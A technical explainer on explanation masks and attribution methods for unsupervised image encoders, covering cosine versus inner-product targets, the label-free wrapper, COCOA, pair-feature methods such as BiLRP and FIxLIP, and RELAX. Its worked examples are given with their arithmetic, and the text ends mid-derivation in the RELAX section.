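# Explanation masks for unsupervised representation learners: what they reveal about embeddings and how to check them

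## Encoders, embeddings and explanation masks

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as a photograph, into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding, or representation. An embedding usually has a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. A good encoder gives similar inputs nearby embeddings, which makes it possible to sort a large collection into clusters, find the nearest neighbours of a new picture, or train a small classifier from few labels. The embedding does not show which parts of the picture shaped it. An explanation mask tries to show this by giving each pixel a value between 0 and 1. High values mark the parts that the embedding depends on, according to the method that produced the mask.

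### Training without labels

Without labels, the training signal has to come from the pictures themselves. Many encoders learn from pairs of views, made by cropping a photograph twice at random and distorting the colours. Training adjusts the network to give both views matching outputs. A network could do this perfectly by giving every picture the same vector, but that vector would be useless. Much of the difference between the methods is in how they prevent this collapse.

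Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) proposed SimCLR in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. SimCLR's loss pulls together the outputs for two views of the same picture and pushes them away from the outputs for the other pictures in the batch. SimCLR computes this loss on the output of a small extra network, the projection head. Users discard the head after training and use its input vector as the embedding.

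*Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* (Caron, Misra and colleagues, 2020) introduced SwAV, which assigns each view to a set of learned cluster centres and trains the network to predict one view's assignment from the other view. A constraint spreads each batch evenly over the centres so that the network can't give every picture the same assignment.

*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduces DINO, which trains a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher" network. The student receives large and small crops of an image, while the teacher receives only the large ones. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. To prevent collapse, DINO centers the teacher's output, which keeps any one coordinate from dominating, and sharpens it, which keeps it from becoming uniform.

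An autoencoder trains two networks without pairs of views. The encoder learns to compress the input to a vector, and the decoder learns to rebuild the input from that vector. After training, practitioners typically keep only the encoder, as Crabbé and van der Schaar note in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (2022).

None of these tasks determines which features the network uses, so a network can succeed by using features its designers did not want. Chen and colleagues noticed that random crops of one photograph mostly share the same colours, so a colour histogram is enough to tell which crops belong together. They suspected that networks would take this shortcut, and distorting the colours as well did improve the embeddings a great deal.

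### Why an embedding is harder to explain than a class score

With a classifier, it is easy to choose what to explain. If one output is the probability of "goldfish" and another the probability of "cow", we can pick either and ask which pixels raise it. Crabbé and van der Schaar give the example of an idealised predictor for prostate cancer patients that outputs the probability of death with treatment and the probability without it. A doctor can ask for an explanation of either output, or of their difference, which is the effect of the treatment.

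Coordinate 317 of an embedding has no such reading. Nor would it help much to go through all the coordinates in turn, because the coordinate system is partly an accident. If one rotates every embedding in a collection in the same way, the individual coordinates change, yet all distances and angles between pictures stay as they were, and a linear classifier could absorb the rotation into its weights. It is safer, then, to explain a relation between vectors. The usual one is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

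$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Suppose an encoder with only two coordinates gives a photograph the embedding (3, 4). Hiding a corner of the photograph changes the embedding to (4, 3), and its similarity to the original is (3×4 + 4×3)/(5×5) = 0.96. Hiding the animal in the middle instead changes the embedding to (5, 0), and the similarity is 15/25 = 0.6, so the animal matters more to this embedding than the corner does.

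*RELAX* (Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues, 2021), which introduces a method that averages over many random masks, gives several reasons for using cosine similarity. Earlier work suggests that a vector's meaning is in its direction, not its length. The formula has no settings to tune, which is important when there are no labels to tune them against. Many unsupervised encoders also use cosine similarity in their training loss. This last reason is weaker for SimCLR, which applies the cosine to the output of the projection head and not to the embedding that people keep. A drawback of cosine similarity is that it ignores changes in length, so if hiding a region shrinks an embedding from (3, 4) to (0.3, 0.4), the similarity is still exactly 1.

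### Hiding parts of the input

The idea of explaining a network by hiding parts of its input began with classifiers. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. On a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the ball was still visible, the network's top prediction became "tennis ball".

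They also made an early measurement on feature vectors. They hid the same part of the face in five pictures of dogs and compared which coordinates rose and which fell. In the network's fifth layer, the changes agreed more closely across dogs when they hid an eye or the nose (0.067 to 0.079, where lower means closer agreement) than when they hid random patches (0.107). By the seventh layer the difference had nearly disappeared. The experiment used only five dogs, but it didn't need a class score.

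A single square can miss evidence that sits in two places, since covering either place leaves the other in view. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide many places at once. Their method draws a small grid of random zeros and ones, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the picture, shifts it by a random amount and multiplies the picture by it. After many such masks $M$, the importance of pixel $\lambda$ in picture $I$ is the average class score $f$ over the masks that keep the pixel:

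$$S(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(I\odot M)\mid M(\lambda)=1\right]$$

*Explaining by Removing* (2020), which presents a general framework for such methods, points out that this reading is exact only if one ignores the enlargement, which leaves many mask values between 0 and 1. Petsiuk and colleagues' method uses only the network's inputs and outputs, not its weights or gradients. In one of their examples, a classifier predicted a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the map attributed that prediction to the one black sheep.

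Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, had taken a different route a year earlier and searched for the best mask by gradient descent. Write $m$ for a mask whose value is 1 where the picture stays and 0 where it goes, and $\Phi(x;m)$ for the picture $x$ after masking. The search can have either of two aims, which Fong and Vedaldi treat as games:

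- The preservation game keeps as little as possible while the class score stays high. It minimises $\lambda\|m\|_1 - f(\Phi(x;m))$.
- The deletion game removes as little as possible while the class score collapses. It minimises $\lambda\|1-m\|_1 + f(\Phi(x;m))$.

The first term in each penalizes the area kept or removed, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. In the deletion game, the mask for the class "chocolate sauce" unexpectedly selected a spoon, and hiding the spoon by hand lowered the score more than hiding the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi checked some of the training pictures, which seemed to contain more spoons than jars.

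The hidden pixels have to be replaced with something, and the choice of fill can affect the result. Fong and Vedaldi tried a constant colour, random noise and blur. They found that an unconstrained search exploits the fill. In one case, the mask drew sharp artificial patterns in the sky that spoiled the classification, while the pole it should have hidden stayed visible. They therefore forced the masks to be smooth and coarse, and jittered them during the search. How unfamiliar a masked picture is to a network may also depend on its training. According to *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026), DINOv2, the successor to DINO, adds a task in which the student receives pictures with some patches masked and has to match the teacher's features for those patches. SimCLR's standard training doesn't include masked patches.

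All three methods can carry over to embeddings if one replaces the class score with the similarity between the embeddings of the masked and unmasked images. RELAX does this with Petsiuk and colleagues' random masks. *Finding NEM-U* (Møller, Igel and colleagues, 2024) uses the preservation game, but trains a network to produce the masks.

### Sufficient and necessary regions

A region of a picture is sufficient if hiding everything else leaves the embedding nearly unchanged. A region is necessary if hiding only that region changes the embedding substantially. Both definitions depend on the fill and on the thresholds chosen for "nearly" and "substantially".

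A region can be sufficient without being necessary. Suppose a photograph shows two birds, and the encoder's embedding reflects that there is a bird but hardly reflects how many. The similarity to the full embedding might be 0.95 with only the left bird visible and 0.94 with only the right (the numbers are invented). Hiding either bird alone keeps the similarity high because the other is still visible, but hiding both drops it to 0.4. Either bird is therefore sufficient and neither is necessary on its own, although the pair together is necessary.

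The preservation game would keep only one bird, probably the smaller, since that takes fewer pixels, and the mask would not show that the other bird would also have been enough. The deletion game would have to remove both, so its mask would be the larger one. Usually the deletion mask is sparser. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that this is because destroying the evidence for a class generally requires removing fewer pixels than must be kept to preserve it. Random masks would mark both birds, though faintly. If each bird is visible half the time and the score is 1 whenever at least one is visible, the score averages 1 when a given bird pixel is visible and 0.75 when a given background pixel is. With only one bird in the picture, the background average would be 0.5, so adding the second bird halves the contrast.

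Experiments are needed to determine whether a real encoder treats two birds as interchangeable. Wickstrøm and colleagues show a photograph with one bird in the foreground and a less conspicuous one behind it. Their maps for three widely used encoders all emphasise the bird in front but differ on the one behind.

The literature often uses loose vocabulary for the difference between necessary and sufficient parts of an image. Fong and Vedaldi describe the spoon as a "minimally sufficient" part, although they found it by deletion, which tests whether a part is necessary. Møller and colleagues explicitly count a set of pixels as informative when it yields an embedding close to that of the full image, which is a criterion of sufficiency. By that standard, leaving one of two interchangeable birds out of a mask is not an error.

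### Three questions about an embedding

Masks are meant to show which pixels move the embedding. Finding out what information the embedding holds takes a different experiment. Chen and colleagues rotated training pictures by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and then trained a small network to recover the rotation from the vector alone. The network was right 67.6% of the time using the embedding, but only 25.6% using the vector after the projection head, about the same as the 25% expected from guessing. A mask could not have revealed this, because orientation does not sit in any one patch of the picture. A mask that covers a bird also doesn't show whether the embedding holds the bird's colour, species or pose.

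A later task may not use every part of the input that affects the embedding. Suppose a classifier built on the two-coordinate encoder uses only the first coordinate. Hiding the background changes the embedding from (3, 4) to (3, 0) and lowers the cosine similarity to 0.6, so a mask would rightly mark the background as important to the embedding, but the classifier's answer does not change. Zeiler and Fergus found a similar case within a single network. On a picture of a car, the strongest feature in the top convolutional layer responded to the text on the car, while the class score depended most on the wheel. Inferring what an embedding depends on from task performance is just as risky. Wickstrøm and colleagues warn that two encoders with similar accuracy on a task need not rely on the same features.

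### The VOC and COCO picture sets

Tests of explanation masks often use photographs in which people have marked the objects. The older of the two common sets, PASCAL VOC, grew through a series of benchmarks between 2005 and 2012. In *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) count 20 object categories and about 11,000 images in VOC, with rectangular boxes around over 27,000 objects and detailed outlines for almost 7,000 of them. Their newer set, COCO, has 328,000 images and 2.5 million outlined objects of 91 types. It has 7.7 objects per image, compared with 2.3 in VOC. Other descriptions of COCO give smaller totals, such as the 80 object categories and 1.5 million instances listed in *Semantic Segmentation based Scene Understanding in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025).

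Such annotations let researchers measure how well a map fits the objects. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), a review of DINO and its successors, cites an early comparison in which maps of the attention weights inside a transformer trained with DINO overlapped with the annotated objects at 45.9% (shared area divided by combined area), against 27.3% for a transformer trained with labels. The gap made it plausible that the training method affects which parts of a picture an encoder favours, although attention maps are not masks in the sense used here, because they are made without hiding any part of the picture.

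The annotations record what people see in a photograph, which is not always what a network depends on. Lin and colleagues labelled "things" such as people, chairs and cars, but not "stuff" such as sky, street and grass. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road under it. A map that correctly marks the road would score lower when compared with the box around the car. Møller and colleagues also merge all the boxes for a class in an image into one annotation, so a mask that keeps one sufficient bird and drops the other of the two leaves part of the annotated area uncovered, even if the embedding barely changes.

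## Turning an embedding into one number that can be explained

Attribution methods score each input feature by its contribution to a single number. To use one on an embedding, someone first has to choose that number, called the explanation target. The choice matters because two reasonable targets can rank the same two patches of an image in opposite order.

### The label-free wrapper

Crabbé and van der Schaar reach their target by way of classifiers. People usually explain only the class with the highest probability. The alternative they propose is to explain every class and weight each class's scores by its probability. Write $a_i(f_j,x)$ for the score that an attribution method gives feature $i$ of input $x$ when it explains output $f_j$. The weighted score is

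$$b_i(f,x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,a_i(f_j,x)$$

With a thousand classes this would take a thousand runs. Many attribution methods are linear, however: the scores for a weighted sum of functions equal the same weighted sum of the separate scores. For a linear method the sum can therefore move inside, and one run is enough:

$$b_i(f,x)=a_i\Big(\sum_j f_j(x)\,f_j,\;x\Big)$$

Nothing in this step requires the outputs to be probabilities. If $f$ is an encoder, the function inside the brackets is the inner product of two embeddings:

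$$g_x(x')=\langle f(x),f(x')\rangle=\sum_j f_j(x)\,f_j(x')$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, whose embedding stays fixed, and $x'$ is the altered picture that the attribution method feeds in. The label-free score of feature $i$ is $a_i(g_x,x)$. Like a class probability function, $g_x$ takes a picture and returns a number, so existing attribution software runs on it without modification. Implementing it takes a few lines of code around the encoder.

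Integrated Gradients is a good example. It starts from an uninformative baseline picture $\bar x$, such as a black one, blends it gradually into $x$, and adds up the gradients along the way:

$$b_i(f,x)=(x_i-\bar x_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial g_x}{\partial x'_i}\big(\bar x+\tau(x-\bar x)\big)\,d\tau$$

SHAP scores a feature by the average change in the output from adding it to the features before it, over all possible orders of the features. It only needs values of $g_x$ for altered inputs, so it also runs unchanged.

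The wrapper also removes the problem of the arbitrary coordinate system. If $T$ is a rotation, then $\langle Tf(x),Tf(x')\rangle=\langle f(x),f(x')\rangle$, so rotating every embedding doesn't change $g_x$ or the scores. The scores still depend on where zero lies. Crabbé and van der Schaar justify the weights by noting that a coordinate at zero typically belongs to an inactive neuron, which then contributes nothing. Zero has no such meaning in an encoder whose last layer can output any value. Adding the same vector to every embedding would change the scores, even though all the distances between embeddings would stay the same.

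### Label-free completeness

An attribution method is complete if its scores add up to the function's value at $x$ minus a constant. For Integrated Gradients the constant is the function's value at the baseline picture. To see why, follow $g_x$ along the path from $\bar x$ to $x$. By the chain rule, its rate of change at step $\tau$ is

$$\frac{d}{d\tau}\,g_x\big(\bar x+\tau(x-\bar x)\big)=\sum_i (x_i-\bar x_i)\,\frac{\partial g_x}{\partial x'_i}\big(\bar x+\tau(x-\bar x)\big)$$

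Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives $g_x(x)-g_x(\bar x)$, and integrating the right side gives the sum of the scores. For SHAP, the constant is the function's average value over a set of reference inputs.

The label-free version follows in one line. Take any complete method with constant $b_0$ and apply it to $g_x$:

$$\sum_i b_i(f,x)=g_x(x)-b_0=\langle f(x),f(x)\rangle-b_0=\|f(x)\|^2-b_0$$

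The scores sum to the squared length of the embedding minus a baseline $b_0$, which is $\langle f(x),f(\bar x)\rangle$ for Integrated Gradients. Crabbé and van der Schaar state the result for methods that are both linear and complete, but the proof uses only completeness. Linearity lets us read the score as a weighted sum over coordinates.

Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but does not guarantee that the method has divided it correctly among the pixels. A method that assigned the whole sum to the top left pixel would also be complete. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore also test the scores by removing pixels.

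### Averaging the coordinates instead

A simpler method is to average the gradients of all the coordinates. This explains the mean of the coordinates, so changes with opposite signs cancel. Suppose the embedding is (3, −3), and brightening a certain pixel by one unit raises the first coordinate by 2 and lowers the second by 2. The average gradient is zero, so the pixel seems irrelevant even though it changes both coordinates. The wrapper multiplies each gradient by the coordinate's value before adding, which gives 3×2 + (−3)×(−2) = 12.

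The average also depends on the coordinate system. If you flip the sign of the second coordinate for every picture in a collection, the distances between pictures and the wrapper's result of 12 stay the same, but this pixel's average gradient changes from 0 to 2.

Contributions can also cancel in the wrapper. If the embedding were (3, 3), the same pixel would score 3×2 + 3×(−2) = 0, because the pixel moves the embedding at right angles to its original direction and the inner product measures only movement along that direction. A zero from the wrapper therefore has a geometric meaning, unlike a zero from the average, but it doesn't mean that the pixel has no effect.

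### Inner product or cosine similarity

RELAX makes the same comparison with cosine similarity in place of the inner product. The two can disagree about which part of a picture matters more. Take a picture with embedding (3, 1) and hide one of three patches at a time (the numbers are invented):

| Hidden patch | Embedding | Inner product with (3, 1) | Cosine similarity to (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
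| none | (3, 1) | 10 | 1 |
| A | (1.5, 0.5) | 5 | 1 |
| B | (3, 0) | 9 | 0.949 |
| C | (6, 0) | 18 | 0.949 |

A matters five times as much as B when measured by the inner product, because hiding A lowers it by 5 and hiding B lowers it by 1. B still matters when measured by cosine similarity, but A doesn't, because hiding A halves the embedding without changing its direction. If the effects of A and B simply add, hiding both gives (1.5, −0.5), whose inner product with the original embedding (3, 1) is 4. The scores 5 and 1 sum to 6, which equals the drop from 10 to 4, as completeness requires.

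Which ranking is right depends on how the embedding is used. A search engine that ranks pictures by angle would return the same neighbours if A were hidden. A classifier that outputs "yes" when the first coordinate exceeds 2 would change its answer if A were hidden, but not if B were.

Hiding patch C rotates the embedding by the same angle as hiding B, but the inner product with the original embedding rises from 10 to 18 because the new vector is longer. The inner product can therefore exceed the squared length of the original embedding, and a patch can get a negative score even though hiding it moves the embedding a long way. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, and any change of direction lowers it.

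The simplest gradient method takes the gradient at the picture $x$ itself. Cosine similarity is at its maximum there, and the gradient of a smooth function at its maximum is zero, so the map is blank for every picture. The inner product's gradient at $x$ is generally nonzero, but it equals half the gradient of $\|f(x)\|^2$, so it shows only how each pixel affects the embedding's length, which has no effect on cosine similarity. For encoders that scale every embedding to length 1, the two targets are identical and the simple gradient is zero for both. Integrated Gradients and masking avoid the zero gradient by evaluating the target away from $x$.

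### Similarity to a chosen corpus

The explanations so far compare the picture only with altered copies of itself. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, object that similarity to the input's own embedding may mean little to people. For a photograph of a dog, a map based on this similarity may highlight what separates the photograph from other dogs, from cats, or from a region of embedding space that corresponds to no sensible picture, and the reader can't tell which.

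Their alternative is COCOA, short for contrastive corpus attribution. (Despite the names, neither the method nor its first author has anything to do with the COCO picture set.) The user supplies two sets of examples: a corpus $C$, to which the picture may be similar, and a foil $F$, with which to contrast it. The explanation target is the average similarity to the corpus minus the average similarity to the foil:

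$$\gamma(x')=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\cos\big(f(x'),f(c)\big)-\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{v\in F}\cos\big(f(x'),f(v)\big)$$

Any attribution method that runs on $g_x$ also runs on $\gamma$. Lin and colleagues use Integrated Gradients, the random masks of Petsiuk and colleagues, and a gradient-based form of SHAP. The input image doesn't have to belong to the corpus. If the corpus is cats and the input is a dog, the scores show which pixels of the dog make its embedding resemble those of cats, which self-similarity can't show.

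The formula has a simple geometric reading. Write $u(x)=f(x)/\|f(x)\|$ for an embedding scaled to length 1. Cosine similarity is the inner product of two such vectors, so $u(x')$ can come out of both sums:

$$\gamma(x')=u(x')\cdot d,\qquad d=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}u(c)-\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{v\in F}u(v)$$

The vector $d$ points from the average foil direction towards the average corpus direction. A pixel gets a high score if it turns the picture's embedding towards $d$. The user's examples affect the explanation only through $d$, no matter how many there are.

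If the corpus averages to (1, 0) and the foil to (0, 1), then $d$ = (1, −1), and the full picture from the earlier example, with embedding (3, 1), has $u$ = (0.949, 0.316) and $\gamma$ = 0.632. Hiding A leaves $\gamma$ unchanged because it doesn't change the embedding's direction. Hiding B turns $u$ into (1, 0) and raises $\gamma$ to 1. Patch B supported the embedding under self-similarity, but with this corpus and foil it lowers $\gamma$ because it makes the picture look more like the foil.

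Inner products could replace cosines here too. When Lin and colleagues repeated their insertion and deletion tests with inner products, COCOA's results hardly changed, while those for self-similarity sometimes changed noticeably.

### What the corpus and foil put into the answer

Subtracting the foil removes what it has in common with the corpus. If the photographs in both sets contain grass to the same extent, the part of the direction due to grass largely cancels, and the grass in the explained picture scores near zero even if the encoder depends on it heavily. If only the corpus photographs contain grass, grass counts toward similarity to the corpus. In a hypothetical case where the corpus shows pet dogs on lawns and the foil shows wolves away from grass, the explanation might mainly highlight the lawn.

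A high score also doesn't show how much of the effect comes from similarity to the corpus and how much from similarity to the foil. When B disappears in the example above, $\gamma$ rises by 0.368, of which 0.316 comes from lower similarity to the foil and only 0.051 from higher similarity to the corpus. Someone who read the map as "what makes this look like the corpus" would therefore be mostly wrong about B.

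Lin and colleagues show that if the corpus consists of several groups, the target is the average of the groups' separate targets, weighted by group size. With 80 photographs of terriers and 20 of poodles, the terrier target has a weight of 0.8 and the poodle target has a weight of 0.2.

Choosing how many examples to sample is easier than choosing the pool to sample from. Lin and colleagues derive how many foil examples are needed for the estimated similarity to lie within a given distance of its true average. For an error below 0.05 with 99% probability, the bound is about 1,060 examples if the embeddings contain no negative values, and about 4,240 otherwise. They used 1,500, with encoders whose embeddings contain no negative values. Their results were much the same for any corpus of 20 or more examples, and even a single corpus example could do well. The bound covers only the noise from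 drawing a finite sample, not whether the pool was a sensible choice.

This step also reintroduces labels, because someone has to know which pictures show dogs to assemble a corpus of dogs. Labelling a few dozen pictures takes little work compared with labelling a training set, and the class can be one the network never trained on. But the result explains only the embedding's position along a direction that a person chose, not the embedding as a whole. COCOA also produces a map even if the encoder has learned nothing about the corpus. Lin and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation and suggest checking beforehand that the embedding contains the information.

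### Captions as corpus and foil

With CLIP, a sentence can take the place of the corpus, so the user doesn't have to collect pictures. CLIP's image encoder and text encoder are trained together on captioned photographs, so that a photograph and a fitting caption get similar embeddings in the same space. Lin and colleagues use captions of the form "This is a photo of a P", where P is a word the user picks. The foil is either the same caption with a different word or about a hundred captions made from the class names of a standard picture set.

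The image maps use 20,000 random masks. Self-similarity gives scattered maps on most of the photographs. In one of a mountain, high and low values are spread over both the mountain and the clouds. Captions give maps that concentrate on the thing described. In a photograph with a bicycle and a car, the map concentrates on whichever one the caption names. It concentrates on the zebras when the word is "zebra" or "stripes", and on the bee when the foil is a flower.

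These examples are a handful of chosen pictures. Lin and colleagues report that "mountain" against "clouds" marks the mountain and that the reversed pair marks the clouds. But swapping corpus and foil reverses $d$, which flips the sign of every score under a linear attribution method, so the second map adds no evidence. The comparison of "bicycle" and "car" against a broad foil is better evidence, because the two maps could have been similar. It still only tests how the image encoder relates to the text encoder. The map omits anything in the picture that changes the image embedding without changing its position relative to those sentences.

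### Scoring pairs of features

All these targets hold one side of the comparison fixed and score the features of the other. When both sides are of interest, for instance when a search engine returns an odd match, single-feature scores lose the information about what matched what. Suppose two photographs each show a bird and a branch, and two encoders both give them a similarity of 10:

- Encoder 1 gets 6 from matching bird with bird and 4 from matching branch with branch.
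- Encoder 2 gets 2 from matching bird with bird, 4 from matching the first bird with the second branch, and 4 from matching the first branch with the second bird.

The bird in each photograph totals 6 and the branch totals 4 under both encoders, so the single-feature maps are identical even though the second encoder mostly confuses birds with branches.

Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, show where the pairs come from, starting with a linear encoder that multiplies the input by a matrix $W$ with columns $W_{:,i}$:

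$$\langle Wx,Wx'\rangle=\sum_{i,i'}\langle W_{:,i},W_{:,i'}\rangle\,x_i\,x'_{i'}$$

Every term in the similarity contains one feature from each input, so no term belongs to a single feature. BiLRP, a method for deep networks, scores these pairs of features. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes an output backwards through the network and at each layer divides it among the neurons that fed into it. BiLRP runs LRP separately for each coordinate of the embedding, on both inputs, so an embedding with $h$ coordinates takes $2h$ backward passes. For each coordinate, it multiplies every score from one input by every score from the other, then adds up the products over the coordinates. The pair scores sum exactly to the similarity only if the network's bias terms are all zero. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) applies BiLRP to learned representations,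 producing a set of weighted links between the features of two pictures.

A second family extends Integrated Gradients. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, work with sentence encoders that process two texts with the same network (this Möller is not the Møller of NEM-U). Let $J_a$ be the matrix of derivatives of the embedding with respect to the input, averaged along the straight path from a reference input $r$ to the input $a$. Then $f(a)-f(r)=J_a(a-r)$, and the same holds for the other input $b$. Multiplying the two differences out gives

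$$\langle f(a)-f(r),\,f(b)-f(r)\rangle=\sum_{i,j}(a-r)_i\,(J_a^{\top}J_b)_{ij}\,(b-r)_j$$

Each term on the right is the score of one pair. The left side equals the similarity of the two texts only if the reference's embedding is zero. To make it zero, Möller and colleagues subtract the reference's embedding from every embedding. They also replace cosine similarity with the inner product, and the encoder then needs further training. Their best encoder's rank correlation with the benchmark's similarity ratings fell only slightly, from 87.6 to 85.9 (on a scale to 100). However, the scores explain the adjusted encoder rather than the original that people download.

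If $f(r)$ is zero and both inputs are the same picture, summing feature $i$'s pair scores over all its partners gives exactly the label-free Integrated Gradients score from the start of this section. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which applying an attribution twice gives pair scores, and summing those over partners recovers the single-feature scores. These totals are enough to show which parts of one input matter while the other stays fixed, though they hide how each total is split among partners. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) maintains that single-feature methods do not suffice for similarity models, which is too strong for that question.

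Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, apply the method to CLIP without retraining, assuming that a black picture or an empty caption has a similarity of about zero to everything. They took COCO photographs with at least two kinds of object, each appearing once, and scored the words for each object against the bounding boxes of both objects. The score between a word and its own object was positive in 97.1% of cases, and the score between a word and the other object was negative in 65.6%. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, for example, the word "dog" often lowers the similarity through the part of the picture that shows the cat, while the word "cat" raises it through the same part. A single-feature map adds these two effects together. Moeller and colleagues compute the scores at a late layer of each encoder,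 where every position already contains information from its neighbours, so a patch's score is not strictly a score for the pixels in it.

Pair scores can come from masks as well. FIxLIP, by Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, hides random sets of image patches and words and fits the resulting similarities with a sum of single and pair terms. For a set $M$ of visible parts the fit is

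$$\hat\nu(M)=e_0+\sum_{i\in M}e_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M}e_{ij}$$

Here the pairs may also lie within one picture, so their scores can show redundancy. If the similarity is 1 when either of the two interchangeable birds is visible and 0 otherwise, the exact fit gives each bird a score of 1 and the pair a score of −1, meaning that the second bird adds nothing once the first is there. Baniecki and colleagues prove that a single-feature score is $e_i+p\sum_{j\neq i}e_{ij}$, where $p$ is the probability that each part stays visible. Each bird therefore gets $1-p$, which is 0.5 at $p=0.5$ and 0.1 at $p=0.9$. They recommend a higher $p$ to keep the masked inputs closer to ordinary ones, but a higher $p$ also shrinks the single-feature scores of redundant features.

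The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of parts. A common version of CLIP with 196 patches and a caption of 30 word pieces has 25,425 pairs. FIxLIP saves some computation by encoding $m$ masked pictures and $m$ masked captions separately and comparing all $m^2$ combinations. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies the same decomposition to a biomedical version of CLIP. For large inputs, Baniecki and colleagues by default keep only the parts with the highest single scores, for example the top 72, and fit the 2,556 pairs among them. This shortcut could discard the two birds, whose single scores are low because each can replace the other.

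## Averaging over random masks (RELAX)

RELAX explains an embedding by comparing it with the embeddings of thousands of randomly masked copies of the same picture. A pixel scores high if the copies that show it tend to have embeddings close to that of the original. Like the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, RELAX needs only the encoder's inputs and outputs, so it works on anything that turns a picture into a vector. Wickstrøm and colleagues also run it on histograms of oriented gradients, a hand-designed description of a picture by its edges. For encoders that combine two pictures in one embedding, they draw a separate mask for each picture.

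### From random grids to a map

For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, RELAX repeats these steps, 3,000 times in the published experiments:

1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells, setting each cell to 1 with probability $p$ (usually 0.5) and to 0 otherwise.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels with bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells and so produces values between 0 and 1.
3. Cut a window of 224 by 224 pixels out of the enlarged grid at a random position, so that the cell borders fall in different places each time.
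4. Multiply the picture by this mask, embed the result and compute its cosine similarity to the embedding of the unmasked picture.

Petsiuk and colleagues devised the first three steps for classifiers. The grid must be coarse because if a separate coin flip determined whether each pixel was masked, every object would keep about half its pixels under every mask, and no object would ever disappear. Wickstrøm and colleagues tried such masks, and the resulting map did not highlight anything useful.

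The score of a pixel is the average of similarity times mask value. Write $h$ for the embedding of the full picture, $\bar h_n$ for its embedding under mask $n$, $s$ for cosine similarity and $M_{ij}(n)$ for the value of mask $n$ at pixel $(i,j)$. With $N$ masks,

$$\bar R_{ij}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}s(h,\bar h_n)\,M_{ij}(n)$$

In practice, Wickstrøm and colleagues use a one-pass algorithm that updates the map after every mask, so there is no need to store the similarities. For each pixel it keeps a running score $R$, a running spread $U$ and the sum $W$ of the mask values so far. When a mask with value $m$ at that pixel gives similarity $s$, the updates are

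$$W\leftarrow W+m,\qquad R_{\text{old}}\leftarrow R,\qquad R\leftarrow R+\frac{m\,(s-R)}{W},\qquad U\leftarrow U+m\,(s-R)(s-R_{\text{old}})$$

After the last mask, the algorithm returns $R$ as the importance and $U/(W-1)$ as the uncertainty.

The algorithm's result differs from the formula's because the algorithm divides the same sum by the total of the mask values instead of the number of masks. If a pixel has mask values of 1, 0.5 and 0 under three masks with similarities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, the formula gives (0.9 + 0.3 + 0)/3 = 0.4, while the algorithm gives (0.9 + 0.3)/1.5 = 0.8. In the algorithm, $R$ is 0.9 after the first mask and 0.8 after the second, and the third leaves it unchanged because it hides the pixel.

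If every pixel had the same total, the two maps would differ only by a constant factor, about 2 when $p$ is 0.5. With a finite number of masks, though, some pixels are visible more often than others, which raises their scores under the formula. The algorithm corrects for this. All the published RELAX experiments use the algorithm.

### Why an irrelevant patch doesn't score zero

For example, a picture might have one object on an irrelevant background. Each patch is visible with probability 0.5, and the similarity is 1 if the object shows and 0.4 if it doesn't. Every mask that shows the object gives a similarity of 1, so the object's normalised score from the algorithm is 1.0. Masks that show a given background patch also show the object only half the time, so that patch scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

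The 0.7 is the average similarity over all masks, so it, not zero, is the baseline for each pixel's score in a RELAX map. A score below the average means that the picture's embedding stays closer to the original when the pixel is hidden than when it is visible. If a display stretches its colour scale from the lowest score to the highest, a map with scores from 0.70 to 0.72 looks as decisive as one with scores from 0.7 to 1.0.

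As with the two birds earlier, a second interchangeable object halves the contrast, here from 0.3 to 0.15, because an irrelevant patch now scores 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.85. With $k$ such objects the contrast is $0.6\,(1-p)^k$, so each further object halves it again at $p=0.5$. Showing less of the picture would help. At $p=0.3$ the contrast for two objects is 0.29, close to the 0.3 for one object at $p=0.5$. But the masked pictures would then look even less like the encoder's training images.

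### What the score measures geometrically

Wickstrøm and colleagues show that the score is an inner product with an average. With $u(h)$ again standing for the embedding $h$ scaled to length 1, cosine similarity gives

$$\bar R_{ij}=u(h)\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}u(\bar h_n)\,M_{ij}(n)$$

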